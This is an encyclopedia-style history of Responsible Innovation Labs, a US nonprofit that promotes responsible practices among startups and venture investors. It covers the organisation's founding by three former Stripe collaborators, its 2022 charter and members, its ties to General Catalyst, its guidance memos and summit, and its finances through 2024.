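# The founding and early history of Responsible Innovation Labs

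## How three former Stripe collaborators started the organisation, 2020–2021

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) is a US nonprofit that asks technology startups and their investors to consider a product's effects on society while it is still being built. Its members are companies and investment firms, and it has tried to give them shared standards and practical guides. Three people who had worked together on Stripe, the online payments company, set it up in 2020. RIL published a charter in June 2022 and became widely known in November 2023, when it issued voluntary commitments on artificial intelligence.

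A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies, called its portfolio companies, in return for part ownership. Many of them fail, and the firm counts on a few growing very large before it sells its stakes, often after a company has listed its shares on a stock exchange. The institutions whose money the firm invests are its limited partners, such as university endowments, pension funds and foundations. RIL's 2022 tax return, reproduced by Intellispect, lists two that later joined RIL, the endowments of Oxford and Princeton. Limited partners can attach conditions to the money they give firms, and firms can do the same when they invest in startups. Much of RIL's early thinking was about which of these three groups to try to influence.

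### What the founders meant by responsible innovation

"Move fast and break things" was an early motto at Facebook, and it became shorthand for building companies by releasing quickly, growing, and dealing with the damage later. Hemant Taneja, managing director of the venture firm General Catalyst, had criticised this approach in print before RIL existed. His article "The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over" was the lead item in Harvard Business Review's *The Daily Alert* on 23 January 2019. It proposed eight questions about a startup's effects on society. Post Status summarised them as questions that every company must be able to answer and every venture capitalist should ask.

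Two years later, Taneja sorted the eight questions into mindset and mechanisms in a Stanford talk, excerpted as *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (Stanford eCorner, 2021). Mindset is whether everyone working on the company, including investors, has thought about the change it is about to cause and the further consequences of that change. A mechanism is something inside the company that catches harm as it appears. His example was the "algorithmic canary", a running measurement of a product's side effects on society, named after the birds that warned miners of gas. Taneja and Nitin Nohria, a former dean of Harvard Business School, had already called for such checks in an article that General Catalyst promoted in *Putting Algorithmic Canaries into Practice* (2021). They cited Facebook as a warning, because Mark Zuckerberg had not intended political interference to flourish there when he started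 it.

By the end of 2021 Taneja had a name for his approach, responsible innovation, and a book about it. In General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* (2021), he defined it as designing a company from the outset for both growth and good. He rejected on commercial grounds the economist Milton Friedman's view that a corporation exists only to enrich its shareholders. He argued that the best investments compound over long periods, and that society allows a company to compound for that long only if the company serves society's long-term interests. The responsible company is therefore also the better investment. The second premise is weak, because tobacco companies compounded for most of a century without serving those interests.

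In practice, the idea was that founders should ask certain questions early. According to *Speaker Series Recap* (Ryan, 2022), Jon Zieger, RIL's first executive director, offered four to an audience of entrepreneurs in April 2022: What will the product look like at scale? What incentives does it create for others? How might someone misuse it? What are the second-order effects? Zieger started with scale because, in his view, many of social media companies' problems are not very serious while the companies are small.

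### The co-founders and the founding date

Zieger had practised law at Perkins Coie, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and advocacy groups. He spent almost a decade at Microsoft, where he oversaw the legal side of search, advertising and other online products. As Stripe's general counsel, he built its legal, compliance, public policy and corporate security functions while it grew from a small startup into one of the largest companies in financial technology. Diede van Lamoen ran Stripe's international expansion and took the company into 25 markets across Asia, Europe and Latin America, according to the profile *Diede van Lamoen*. He had also founded Groupon China, and he co-founded Commure, a health technology company.

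Taneja was an early investor in Stripe but never worked there. The biography accompanying Stanford eCorner's *Build, Don’t Break* lists Stripe alongside Snap, Grammarly and Gusto, which he also backed early. His firm, General Catalyst, had a second tie to van Lamoen through Commure, which it says it helped to create. RIL therefore began within one investor's network, which affected whom it could talk to.

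Accounts differ on Taneja's role in the founding. In September 2021 Zieger described RIL's beginnings in an interview with the Stanford professor Riitta Katila, available as Stanford eCorner's *What is Responsible Innovation?* (2021), and called Taneja one of RIL's "key partners". Three months later Taneja called himself a co-founder and the chair of its advisory board. When it announced its charter, Responsible Innovation Labs (2022) named all three men as co-founders. *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use* (Confino, 2023) calls Taneja the founder near the top but later credits him together with two former Stripe executives. The joint credit is accurate. Zieger probably called Taneja a partner because Zieger was running the organisation day to day while Taneja was running a venture firm.

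RIL was incorporated in 2020, not founded in June 2022, the month of the charter, as InfluenceWatch has it. In its tax return for 2023, which Siviq reproduces, RIL gave 2020 as its year of formation and Delaware as its legal home. For a corporation such as RIL, the year of formation means the year of incorporation; the form does not ask for the day. RIL reported no contributions for 2020 and $614,060 for 2021. ProPublica's summary of the filings shows that it spent $289,216 in 2021, including $10,358 in pay for Zieger and $3,750 for van Lamoen. Taneja took no pay. RIL was small but already active that year, and Zieger told his Stanford audience in the summer that it had a team and a large class of interns. It launched publicly in December 2021, when Taneja wrote that he and his partners had announced it "earlier this week".

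### Why Zieger wanted it

Zieger left Stripe at the beginning of 2020, took some time off, and then began talking with former colleagues and friends in the industry. By his account at Stanford, they had all done very well out of technology and thought that ambitious technology companies would be essential to progress on climate change, education and healthcare. They also thought that the industry had moved very fast and broken some things that are very hard to fix. Zieger disliked the bloodless way people often discuss this, as a matter of growth or shareholder value, and said that for him the work had moral force. Taneja, by contrast, bases his case on returns.

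Two of Zieger's career experiences explain what he hoped to change. The first was Stripe's approach to its regulators. A company that moves other people's money in the United States eventually needs a money transmission licence. When Stripe was two years old and not yet regulated, Zieger's team went to the annual conference of the state officials who issue those licences, booked a hospitality suite, invited the officials in, and explained what the company did and how to reach it. This was around 2014, when Uber was known for establishing itself in a city first and dealing with the authorities afterwards. Zieger thought Stripe's approach had worked better for the business and the public, though he warned against taking the comparison too far because the two businesses were different. The example is also limited because Stripe had a regulator to visit and a licence to work towards, which founders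 lacked for most of the problems RIL took up.

The second experience was a missed chance at a conference on news selected by algorithms, which Zieger attended in 2008 or early 2009. The Associated Press, which hosted it, was mainly worried about Google News, but academics there raised the problem of filter bubbles, in which software shows people more of what they already like and so sorts them into separate worlds of information. People from Google, Facebook and other companies discussed the problem, but the prevailing answer, as Zieger remembered it, was that there was little to worry about because most people got their news from newspapers and television.

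Zieger imagined a company that doubted the academics' warning but measured the problem anyway, tracked the number, and acted if it rose. This is the same idea as Taneja's algorithmic canary. Zieger was not arguing that someone should have stopped Facebook. He thought it was important to act early because a company's incentives become harder to change as it ages. Founders can at first choose how the business will make money, but later they have built teams around that choice and made promises to investors about it, and the incentives begin to drive the company's decisions. In his account, Facebook could once have chosen a business model that did not depend on holding people's attention. He admitted that it is impossible to know whether measuring filter bubbles in 2009 would have changed anything.

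### How the plan changed

This reasoning led Zieger and his partners to their first plan, which was to reach companies while they were young. They tested it in about 100 conversations with founders by the summer of 2021, and also interviewed investors and other nonprofits. General Catalyst made many of the introductions, to its own portfolio companies. Zieger was grateful for this access, which he could not have got through cold emails. But it also meant that many of the founders he heard from had taken money from a firm whose head was publicly committed to the cause, and they may well have been friendlier to it than founders in general.

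The interviews convinced Zieger that the gap was in delivery, which he called a "last mile" problem. Universities, nonprofits and industry groups had already done much good thinking about responsible technology, but little of it reached the founders making the decisions. Although RIL would have to invent some things, a large part of its job was to find the best existing work and make it usable for busy people. Zieger found other organisations working on related problems, but none building practical tools for people who run companies, at least not in the way he had in mind.

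The same interviews showed that the first plan would not work. In a very young company, almost every problem threatens the company's survival, including finding customers, hiring, raising the next round of money and making something people want. One founder, or a team of two or three, handles all of this at once, and ethics is one more job for the same people. Founders told Zieger that they cared a lot about responsibility but had little time for anything that did not help them grow faster. Diversity was the exception, because it directly affected hiring and founders knew that a lopsided team would hurt them later. Privacy, security, sustainability and the ethics of AI got whatever time was left over. Zieger said that anyone who had worked around startups should have seen this coming. The founders' answers are also hard to reconcile with Taneja's claim that responsibility pays. Perhaps it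 does over twenty years, but a founder with a few months' money in the bank has to plan for a much shorter period.

RIL also looked for outside pressure that could make up for the founders' lack of time. Employees of west coast technology companies were already willing to protest, and more investors in public markets were judging companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. But ESG investors had generally not considered the problems specific to companies built on new technology, and private companies disclose so little that complaints tended to fade after a single conversation. For a while Zieger's group thought that limited partners were the answer. If endowments and pension funds insisted on responsible practices, venture firms would have to do the same, and startups would follow.

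Zieger said that the idea of working through limited partners had proved unfruitful "for a variety of reasons", but he did not name any. One likely obstacle is that the most successful venture firms can choose whose money they accept, so an endowment that makes demands risks losing its place in the fund. RIL later tried again. In its return for 2023, it described new and still "nascent" efforts to engage limited partners, and said it had convened institutions with a combined total of more than $500 billion in assets.

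By the summer of 2021 RIL had turned to older companies, from two or three years before a stock-market listing to shortly after one. These companies had solved most of the problems that preoccupied young founders. They employed people who already worked on part of the subject, such as a general counsel, a head of personnel or a chief diversity officer, and who could discuss a draft in detail. They also needed answers, because a company about to go public will have to tell investors something about diversity or privacy. RIL needed users who would try its tools and report what was wrong with them, which Zieger had learned at Stripe was the fastest way for a new organisation to improve. Founders with no time could not do this.

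Zieger still believed that reaching a company earlier was likely to have a greater effect. If incentives harden as a company ages, they are largely fixed by two years before its listing. He hoped to develop the tools with older companies first and then pass them on to younger ones. But a tool that is useful to a general counsel may not help a founder who has no general counsel, and RIL had not yet shown that this approach could work.

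### Platform governance, the first project

Chance played a large part in RIL's choice of platform governance as its first subject. By platform governance, Zieger meant a company's decisions about who may use its product, when to withdraw access, and by what process. He said that in November 2020 RIL had been planning to start with a different subject. Then, on 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Twitter banned Trump, and Amazon Web Services, which rents computing capacity to many websites, stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with his supporters. This effectively took Parler offline.

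Social media companies had argued about such decisions for years. In January 2021, companies far from that argument were drawn into it. Many had an acceptable-use policy of only a sentence or two in their terms of service. Zieger compared these policies to what lawyers call holding statements, which fill a space until someone has time to think. Several of the companies came to RIL for help, partly because Zieger had worked on the subject for much of his career and knew their general counsels. He took no position on whether Twitter and Amazon had decided rightly.

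RIL borrowed its method from Patrick Collison, one of Stripe's founders, who used to approach hard problems by talking to the best-informed people he could find and distilling what they told him into a decision. RIL interviewed founders and outside experts and reviewed the research, aiming to condense it all into a framework that companies could test, though testing had not begun as of September 2021.

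Katila asked whether governments might do this job instead. Speaking for himself, Zieger said that most companies would welcome regulation of platform governance if it were clear and prescriptive. Without it, he said, companies have to judge each case themselves, with angry employees or customers on either side. They sometimes reverse a decision within days though the facts have hardly changed, which makes everyone cynical. But he expected a broad duty to carry out some kind of diligence rather than clear rules. That would add legal risk and still leave companies to make the hard judgements. He concluded that the core of the answer would have to come from industry, with some regulation over time.

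Taneja reached the same conclusion that December for a different reason. He argued that regulators lack the technical understanding and the access to information they would need to oversee AI, and that if they visited a data centre they would see only servers. Earlier in the year he and Nohria had called for partnership with regulators and for innovators to accept oversight of their inventions, so his position had either shifted or depended on the audience. Both arguments have some merit, but the people making them have a stake in the answer. A law could also partly solve the problem of access by requiring companies to hand over the information.

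### Two tests of success

At the end of the Stanford interview, Zieger described two tests by which RIL would judge itself. The first was how many companies used its frameworks to make decisions, though he said other people's frameworks would do as well if they were good. The second, and perhaps the more important, was whether venture capital firms, private equity firms and other investors used RIL's standards as a criterion for investing. He called venture capital the petrol in the engine of the innovation economy. Its investors already had views about which technologies they wanted to see in the world, and he wanted them to have a view about responsibility too, and to turn companies away on that basis.

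The second test revived the idea behind the failed approach to limited partners, but applied it to the investors they fund. It is demanding because investors would have to pass up deals, and an outsider could check it only if firms disclosed what they had turned down and why. Both tests measure adoption, and a company could use a framework faithfully and still do harm. Zieger himself told the students in his audience that researchers knew far too little about how companies' practices relate to outcomes. RIL was still some way from applying the second test. It planned to build tools first and eventually turn them into standards that investors could adopt.

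## The 2022 charter and the first members

Nine months later, on 13 June 2022, Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) announced that its advisory board of 15 executives, investors and academics had ratified a charter, and that a first large group of members had committed to it. The members would form working groups around the charter's five pillars and write standards for responsible innovation, which RIL planned to publish in the fourth quarter of that year. RIL said its mission was to create standards that serve "the needs of a global society" and to build enduring companies that make technology a force for good. Zieger called the charter and the coalition important steps but said the work was only just beginning.

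### What members agreed to

The commitment was general. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Responsible Innovation Labs*, the page on a grant it made in 2023, members agreed to pursue two approaches to building a company: innovating intentionally, and operating with accountability and transparency. Intentional innovation means asking early what a product might do to people and what could go wrong, a habit Zieger and Taneja had been urging on founders. The charter also set out a list of values. Venture firms further agreed to bring technology companies from their networks into RIL.

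The announcement did not require members to report on their conduct, submit to an audit or change anything by a particular date. Membership appears to have been free, since RIL reported no dues income in its 2022 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces.

A venture firm that joined RIL promised to support the effort to write standards, and could go on investing as before. This fell well short of the test Zieger had set at Stanford, that investors should use RIL's standards to choose companies. He had also wanted acquirers to apply them, and expected the resulting transparency to raise the standards over time. RIL could not ask for any of this in June 2022 because it had no standards yet.

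### From four pillars to five

RIL did not name the five pillars in its announcement, but it listed five values in the tax return: shared prosperity, sustainability, respecting people, societal responsibility and championing inclusion. These are almost certainly the pillars, because there are five of them and four match the four pillars that Zieger had presented in 2021. RIL did not define them there, so the best guide to what they require of a company is his explanation of the earlier set, recorded by Stanford eCorner.

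Respecting people corresponds to Zieger's pillar on privacy, safety and security. Under it, a company should treat users as autonomous people whose data and decisions have their own value and dignity, and build its systems and internal rules accordingly. Championing inclusion corresponds to openness and diversity, which he thought was in many ways the foundation for the rest. He was concerned with who takes part, at every level of a company, in deciding which problems matter. He thought a company that gets this wrong will also struggle to consider the interests of society. He gave performance reviews as an example of neglected work. They largely determine how a technology company distributes pay, promotions and power, but people discussing diversity seldom examine them closely, and very little research measures their effects.

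Shared prosperity replaces economic opportunity and inclusion. It covers who gains and who loses from a company's products, including whose jobs disappear and whose problems the company chooses to solve. Zieger wanted the industry to share its gains widely rather than concentrate them among a few. Sustainability is the new name for the old environment pillar. Zieger considered climate change in many ways the biggest crisis facing humanity, and thought technology companies could help solve it or make it worse.

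The societal responsibility pillar is new. InfluenceWatch's paraphrase of the charter includes innovation that promotes healthy societies, which is probably this pillar. Nitin Nohria, by then executive chairman of Thrive Capital, said in the launch announcement that the next great companies would tackle "threats to democracy" as well as inequity, privacy and sustainability. The 2021 pillars did not obviously cover harm to democracy. Filter bubbles, for example, can damage public debate even if every user's data is safe and the company's staff is diverse.

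The new list was broader but vaguer. Privacy and security are established fields with their own laws and specialists, and a company can check its practices against those laws. "Respecting people" gives a general counsel much less guidance, and a working group on it would first have to define the term. Neither list named artificial intelligence, which became RIL's main subject within about a year.

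### A political reading of the charter

InfluenceWatch, a project of the conservative Capital Research Center, reads the charter as political. It describes RIL as devoted to building "left-of-center values like diversity and inclusion" into new technology, and counts environmental sustainability among those values. By its account, the charter also says that technology companies cannot focus only on growth, near-term profit, speed or scale.

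RIL made its case in commercial terms. In the 2022 return, it said it wanted to show how responsible innovation "leads to value creation" while benefiting people who are not shareholders. A later mission statement, reproduced by the charity-rating website Charity Navigator, lists helping startups "drive competitive advantage" first, before human flourishing and the avoidance of harm.

These accounts are compatible, because InfluenceWatch was describing the charter's aims and RIL was giving companies reasons to adopt them. The label "left-of-center" fits the parts on diversity and climate reasonably well, but fits those on privacy and anticipating misuse rather poorly. A more serious problem is that RIL did not explain, in the announcement or the return, what a member should do when following one of the values costs money and brings no advantage. The business case cannot settle what to do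 in that situation, which is when a charter would matter most.

### The 40 members

General Catalyst published the full list of 40 members in June 2022. Twenty-one were firms that mainly invest directly in companies. Most of these were venture capital firms, such as Bessemer Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, but the group also included Kinnevik, a Swedish investment company, and Galvanize Climate Solutions. Five members were limited partners or firms that invest in venture funds for their clients: the Oxford and Princeton endowments, Hall Capital Partners, Knightsbridge Advisers and Vintage Investment Partners. Thirteen were operating companies. The last, OneTen, is a nonprofit that works to get Black Americans without college degrees into better jobs.

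Nearly two-thirds of the members were investors, which suited Zieger's hope of making responsibility a condition of funding. Some of the companies were at the stage RIL had decided to aim for. Samsara, which makes sensors and software for vehicle fleets, and Warby Parker, which sells glasses, had both gone public in 2021. Stripe, which connected the three co-founders, was not on the list of members.

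### General Catalyst's role

General Catalyst explained its support for RIL by describing how it invests, in terms close to Taneja's definition of responsible innovation. It wanted companies to anticipate unintended consequences, to consider all their stakeholders at the start and at later turning points, and to make a business case as well as a social one. Its main example was healthcare, where it hoped to replace "sick care" with a system that keeps people well and costs less.

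The firm also credited this commitment with giving it the "unique privilege" of working with companies such as Warby Parker and Guild Education, implying that a reputation for responsibility helped it win deals. RIL could make that reputation more valuable, though less so if every rival gained the same reputation.

At least eight of the 13 operating companies had financial ties to General Catalyst or Taneja. The firm named Warby Parker, Guild and Cityblock Health as companies it had partnered with, and Transcarent, a healthcare company, as one it had helped to create. Taneja's biography on the General Catalyst website lists Gusto, Ro and Samsara among the companies he has backed, and Worth, a business magazine, lists Grammarly among his early investments. These connections were generally the firm's as well as his own. Sifted's profile *General Catalyst* includes Gusto and Samsara among the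 businesses the firm has supported.

The advisory board had even closer ties to the firm. Three of its 15 members held posts at General Catalyst: Taneja, who chaired the board; Ken Chenault, the former head of American Express; and Ken Frazier, the former head of the drug company Merck, who had joined the firm in July 2021. Five more were founders or chief executives of companies the firm had backed: Cityblock, Gusto, Guild, Transcarent and Warby Parker. Together, these eight made up a majority of the board. A ninth member, the Harvard Business School professor Youngme Moon, had a looser tie as a director of Warby Parker. Other members came from elsewhere, including the former IBM chief executive Sam Palmisano and Lila Preston of Generation Investment Management. The board had no serving policymaker, although RIL said that its mission depended on working with policymakers.

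Eleven of the 15 board members came from organisations on the membership list, so nine of the 40 "new" members already had people on the board that had just ratified the charter. General Catalyst, one of the nine, also issued the announcement through the press-release service GlobeNewswire.

Legal control of RIL lay with a much smaller group, the three co-founders, who were the only directors listed in the 2022 return. In its account of its 2023 work, given in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs*, RIL described expanding the board and strengthening the board's oversight as future opportunities. ProPublica's summary of the 2024 return still lists only the co-founders and two paid employees.

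An organisation that sets standards for an industry has to be able to embarrass its backers, and RIL was badly placed to do this in 2022. If a working group had proposed a rule that Gusto or Warby Parker was breaking, the people with the most influence over the proposal would have included the heads of both companies and one of their investors. This does not show that General Catalyst shaped the charter to suit itself, and the charter was so general that the firm would have had little reason to. Competitors such as Bessemer and Khosla also joined, which they are unlikely to have done if they had thought RIL served a rival's interests. But joining required very little of them, so their membership is weak evidence of RIL's independence.

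General Catalyst remained prominent when RIL turned to AI. *Overview*, RIL's 2023 description of the coalition drafting its AI protocol, lists 20 people in the core working group, including three from General Catalyst. Another member ran Grammarly, and another ran Hippocratic AI, which Taneja had co-founded.

### The missing standards

RIL seems never to have published the standards it had promised for the fourth quarter of 2022. *Resources*, the list of practical material in its newsletter, has one post from that quarter, dated 1 November. The post presented new data in support of "shared, actionable frameworks", so RIL was still arguing for frameworks a month into the quarter when it was due to publish them. Posts in RIL's *Events* from the same months advertise its Founders Summit. The platform governance framework, begun in 2021, is also missing from *Resources*.

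RIL may have published things outside its newsletter, but it claimed no published standards for the five pillars in its tax return either. The return's description of its work, which RIL wrote in 2023, was detailed enough to mention its dinners for founders and the speakers at its events. RIL wrote that it was preparing to launch standards for responsible AI in startups in the fourth quarter of 2023. It launched the AI protocol on schedule in November with the US commerce secretary, as Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported.

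The original plan was probably too large. RIL had given itself about six months to produce standards on subjects as different as carbon emissions and inclusion. It had a handful of employees, and its working groups were drawn from organisations with their own businesses to run. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and AI became urgent for startups and their investors. RIL had chosen platform governance in much the same way.

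The change of subject also changed the kind of guidance RIL was writing. RIL divided the planned AI protocol into steps a company can carry out: commitment, transparency, forecasting of risks and benefits, auditing, and continual improvement. These steps develop the charter's two approaches, but none corresponds to a specific one of the five values.

### How the membership grew

RIL did better at recruiting. By August 2023, InfluenceWatch listed 56 members, including all of the original 40. The 16 newcomers included the venture firm Cowboy Ventures, the emergency-data company RapidSOS and the Ford Foundation. Nobody had left in 14 months, perhaps as much because membership required little as because members were satisfied.

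In the 2022 return, RIL gave a much higher figure of "nearly 100 member firms and advisors". This figure includes individual advisers as well as organisations. It also counts anyone who supported either the charter or at least one of RIL's separate commitments, such as the one on AI. Bain Capital Ventures, Mayfield and IVP, which the return lists among the investors that had joined RIL, are not among the 56 charter members of August 2023. They had probably signed up only for the AI work. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that support for the charter had more than doubled from the original 40.

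In its account of 2023, RIL classed attendance, signatories and the size of its supporters' assets as inputs, and said it needed better ways to measure its impact.

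## Early programs, funding and staff

RIL's working groups seem never to have published their standards. Its staff did write short guides to hard questions that news events raised for technology companies. They also ran events, the largest of which was a summit for founders in November 2022. Some of this work came before the charter.

### Guidance on current events

Responsible Innovation Labs published an open letter on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The letter urged technology chief executives to act at once and gave them questions to consider. The organization published a memo on reproductive rights on 29 June, five days after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and a report on tools for measuring a company's carbon emissions on 30 September.

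Responsible Innovation Labs' fourth guide of the year, the *RIL Guidance Memo* (2022), is dated 6 October, but RIL did not add it to its newsletter until the following January. The memo covered the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had released two days earlier. The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and should not discriminate. People should have control over their data, should know when a system is making decisions about them and why, and should be able to turn to a human where appropriate. The White House office stated that the Blueprint was not binding, and RIL repeated this, but RIL thought the examples accompanying the principles could show where future laws and enforcement were heading.

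RIL then took companies through three questions. The first was whether the Blueprint applied to them, or would in future. To answer it, a company read about real failures and looked for its own equivalent. RIL reprinted about 35 such failures from the Blueprint. A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would find a close match in a hiring tool that was trained on a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A less similar case involved cameras in one company's delivery vans, which penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Some drivers lost bonuses as a result. The startup might ask whether it, too, scores people on things they cannot control.

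The second question is what the company's principles for AI are. RIL advised companies to write their own or adapt someone else's, debate them among the leadership, and share them with employees and customers. The third is how to put the principles into practice. RIL recommended an ethics review board of outside experts, legal counsel, and engineering and business leaders from the company, ideally with outsiders in the majority. The board would research ethical questions as they came up and make clear recommendations. A company could start with three outside experts and two employees.

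RIL turned a long government document into something a company could begin within a month, which is the "last mile" work Zieger had described in 2021. The board is the most useful part, but also the least finished. RIL did not explain whether management had to respond to the board, whether the board could delay a product, or who should refer questions to it, which matters because executives will not refer problems they fail to notice.

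RIL also left testing out of its three steps, although its summary of the Blueprint included independent evaluation. The omission is odd because Zieger and Taneja had both strongly emphasized measuring harm. The startup could find the fault in its hiring software by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the word "women's", while adopting good principles alone might not reveal it. A year later, RIL made auditing one of the steps in its AI protocol.

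### The Founders Summit

RIL and the Startups and Society Initiative (SSI) co-hosted the Responsible Innovation Founders Summit on 10 November 2022, in San Francisco, New York and online. SSI was a nonprofit think tank that Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negron had launched in 2020. Resner had co-founded a technology company and had seen few tools, and no community, for people who wanted to build one responsibly. Betaworks, a New York startup investor, described the summit as being for founders of companies ranging from brand-new ones to those with more than 500 people. This was a wider audience than RIL had chosen in 2021, when it decided to concentrate on older companies.

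InfluenceWatch lists sessions on inclusive prosperity and on responsible innovation for venture capital. In its 2022 tax return, RIL highlighted two others, almost certainly from the summit. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies bias in search engines, talked with a leading venture investor, and Raina Kumra led a session for early-stage founders. Kumra co-wrote Ethical OS, a toolkit for anticipating how a technology might cause harm.

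The agenda also included a survey of technology executives, employees and "informed citizens". Vanham, Meyer and Murray (2022), in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker*, reported that most respondents thought the industry had so far failed at responsible innovation. Most also expected technology to do society more harm than good unless companies adopted deliberate frameworks for innovating responsibly. The journalists gave no sample size, percentages or question wording, so the size of these majorities is unknown. If the second question was close to their paraphrase, it was a leading question that favored the view that the world needed what RIL was trying to make.

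Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dissolved its responsible innovation team that summer, and Twitter had dismissed its ethical AI team the week before the summit. Taneja told Vanham that companies like Meta had lacked "the right guidance, governance, and business model" early on, so their efforts were reactive. He contrasted them with Stripe and Transcarent, two companies he had backed. He thought their business models had a positive impact built in, so they did not have to choose between impact and return.

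Zvika Krieger, who used to lead Meta's team, gave the simpler explanation that such teams have to show more impact to survive when money is tight. He pointed out that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because nobody wants to use a toxic platform. The two explanations are compatible, but Krieger's undercuts the idea that responsibility reliably pays, since Meta evidently kept the work it thought its business needed and cut the rest. At Twitter, Elon Musk had just taken over and dismissed half the staff, so the loss of one team there is weak evidence for either view. A year earlier, the head of that team, Rumman Chowdhury, had given the closing talk at SSI's summit, on why responsible technology is a business imperative.

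Attendance figures for the 2022 summit differ. InfluenceWatch, citing RIL's page about the event, gives nearly 500 people across the two cities and online, and RIL reported the same number in its tax return. But the Startups and Society Initiative later wrote that the summit it co-hosted with RIL had drawn more than 700. The Ford Foundation's *Why Impact Investing Needs to Prioritize Public Interest Technology*, a 2023 article that Resner helped write, states that the summit attracted more than 700 leaders "each year since 2020".

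The third version cannot be right, and nearly 500 is the better figure for 2022. *FutureProof Tech Summit*, the Startups and Society Initiative (SSI) page for its October 2021 event, reports a little over 150 participants and about 50 more in person in New York. Adding those 200 to the nearly 500 from 2022 gives about 700, so the larger figure is probably a total for SSI's summits over several years, which SSI later attached to the 2022 event alone. It could also be a count of registrations.

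### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served about half of all US startups with venture funding. On 9 March 2023, amid doubts about the bank's finances, many investors told their companies to withdraw their money. So many companies withdrew at once that the bank failed the next day, leaving startups unsure whether they could pay their staff.

Taneja organised the investors' response. After a series of video calls on the Friday, he posted a joint statement on Twitter (Roof and Anand, 2023, *Silicon Valley Bank draws support from 100-plus venture capital and investing firms*). The signatories called the bank a trusted partner and said they would keep working with it if another institution bought it. About 125 firms had signed by Saturday afternoon. Taneja said that the run was "an unintended consequence" of investors trying to do right by their own companies, and that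 he wished they had advised companies to withdraw three to six months' operating money instead of everything. Even those withdrawals might have been too much for the bank if every company had made them on the same day.

Taneja did all this as head of General Catalyst. Roof and Anand credited the firm with leading the effort and did not mention RIL, and he signed an opinion piece about the collapse for The Information as the firm's chief executive. RIL's contribution was smaller and came later. It held a webinar on risk and governance on 28 March, with Stephanie Peng, Kyle Doherty and Stacie Faggioli as speakers, and published a guide to treasury management (how a company holds and protects its cash) on 5 June. Such a guide could help a startup avoid keeping all its money in one bank, but it could not have stopped the run, because it was sensible for each company to withdraw its money.

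Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) described RIL as a coalition that "first became known for its work around the collapse" of the bank. The chronology is wrong, since RIL had announced 40 members nine months before the collapse and Fortune had covered its summit. Axios probably confused Taneja's statement with RIL's work, which is understandable because Taneja chaired RIL's advisory board and some firms that supported his statement, such as Khosla Ventures, were also RIL members. RIL may have helped behind the scenes, but its public work on the bank was a webinar and a guide.

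### Money

RIL nearly ran out of money in 2022. It spent $620,151, including $496,800 on programs, according to Impala, a database of nonprofits. It raised only $353,253 and covered the difference with the previous year's surplus. The figures below come from ProPublica.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $614,060 | $289,216 | $324,844 |
| 2022 | $353,253 | $620,151 | $57,946 |
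| 2023 | $981,435 | $832,493 | $206,888 |
| 2024 | $2,490,600 | $1,136,191 | $1,561,297 |

At the end of 2022, RIL had enough money left for about five weeks of spending at that year's rate. It had promised standards on five subjects for the last quarter of 2022, and the shortage of money may partly explain why they did not appear. Almost all the spending was on people. The return, as Intellispect reproduces it, lists about $332,000 for five employees, including benefits and payroll taxes, and $262,000 for outside services. RIL entered nothing under conferences, so either it recorded the cost of the summit under other headings or SSI paid it.

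Foundations then helped fund RIL. The Ford Foundation gave $250,000 in 2023 through the Hopewell Fund, a nonprofit that passes on grants and manages projects for donors. If RIL received the full amount that year, it made up about a quarter of the year's contributions. For 2024, Impala lists three funders: Ford, the Pivotal Philanthropies Foundation and Taneja's family foundation. One grant that year was for more than $1 million, over 40% of RIL's revenue.

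RIL earned nothing from services in any of these years. In its account of 2023, it said it had to refine its strategy and business model before seeking regular income from industry. Relying on grants is normal for a young nonprofit, and charging would have put off some of the founders RIL wanted to reach. But RIL told companies that responsibility would make them more valuable, and charging them for help with it would have been a good test of whether they believed this.

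### Three executive directors

According to RIL's 2022 return, Zieger worked full time that year and received $21,208 in pay and $40,441 in other compensation. The product manager, Luisa Reyes, earned $120,000. By the time RIL was assembling its AI coalition in 2023, its list of participants gave Jama Adams's title as interim executive director. That year's return lists her as chief operating officer, with pay of $205,910.

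Gaurab Bansal, who had worked in the White House, took over as permanent executive director in September 2023. Zieger stayed on as president and a director, and his pay fell to $4,500 that year and to nothing in 2024, when Bansal earned $260,000. RIL now had to raise money every year for a professional director's salary, after being run by a founder who could afford to work for very little.

Bansal arrived two months before RIL was due to launch its AI commitments and hold its second annual summit, both in mid-November. RIL went ahead with the commitments. According to Cause IQ, it postponed the summit to 2024 to review its programs and build a larger reserve, and Bansal began work on a new business model.

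### The programs after 2023

RIL seems not to have held the postponed summit in 2024. It lists no events between the bank webinar of March 2023 and August 2025, although the list is incomplete. It continued to publish guidance on current events, but less often. In April 2024 it released a playbook to help startups prepare for the risks of an election year, and in December it published a post on what the result might mean for them. Bansal also argued in FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that policymakers should include early-stage companies in decisions about AI.

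In July 2025 RIL held an invitation-only symposium in San Francisco on AI and work. Taneja and Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, both spoke. The invitation, *AI Builders*, appealed almost entirely to companies' own advantage, whereas Zieger had also made a moral case. *AI Builders* said that companies that planned for the effects on workers would grow faster, and that those that dealt with policymakers early would prevent "regulatory friction".

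SSI joined RIL in 2025. SSI's founders wrote that they would move on to other parts of the field and leave RIL to continue the shared mission. They also left a primer for founders, based on more than 100 interviews. They thought responsible innovation had become far better known in five years, and saw the attacks on it as a sign that it resonated.

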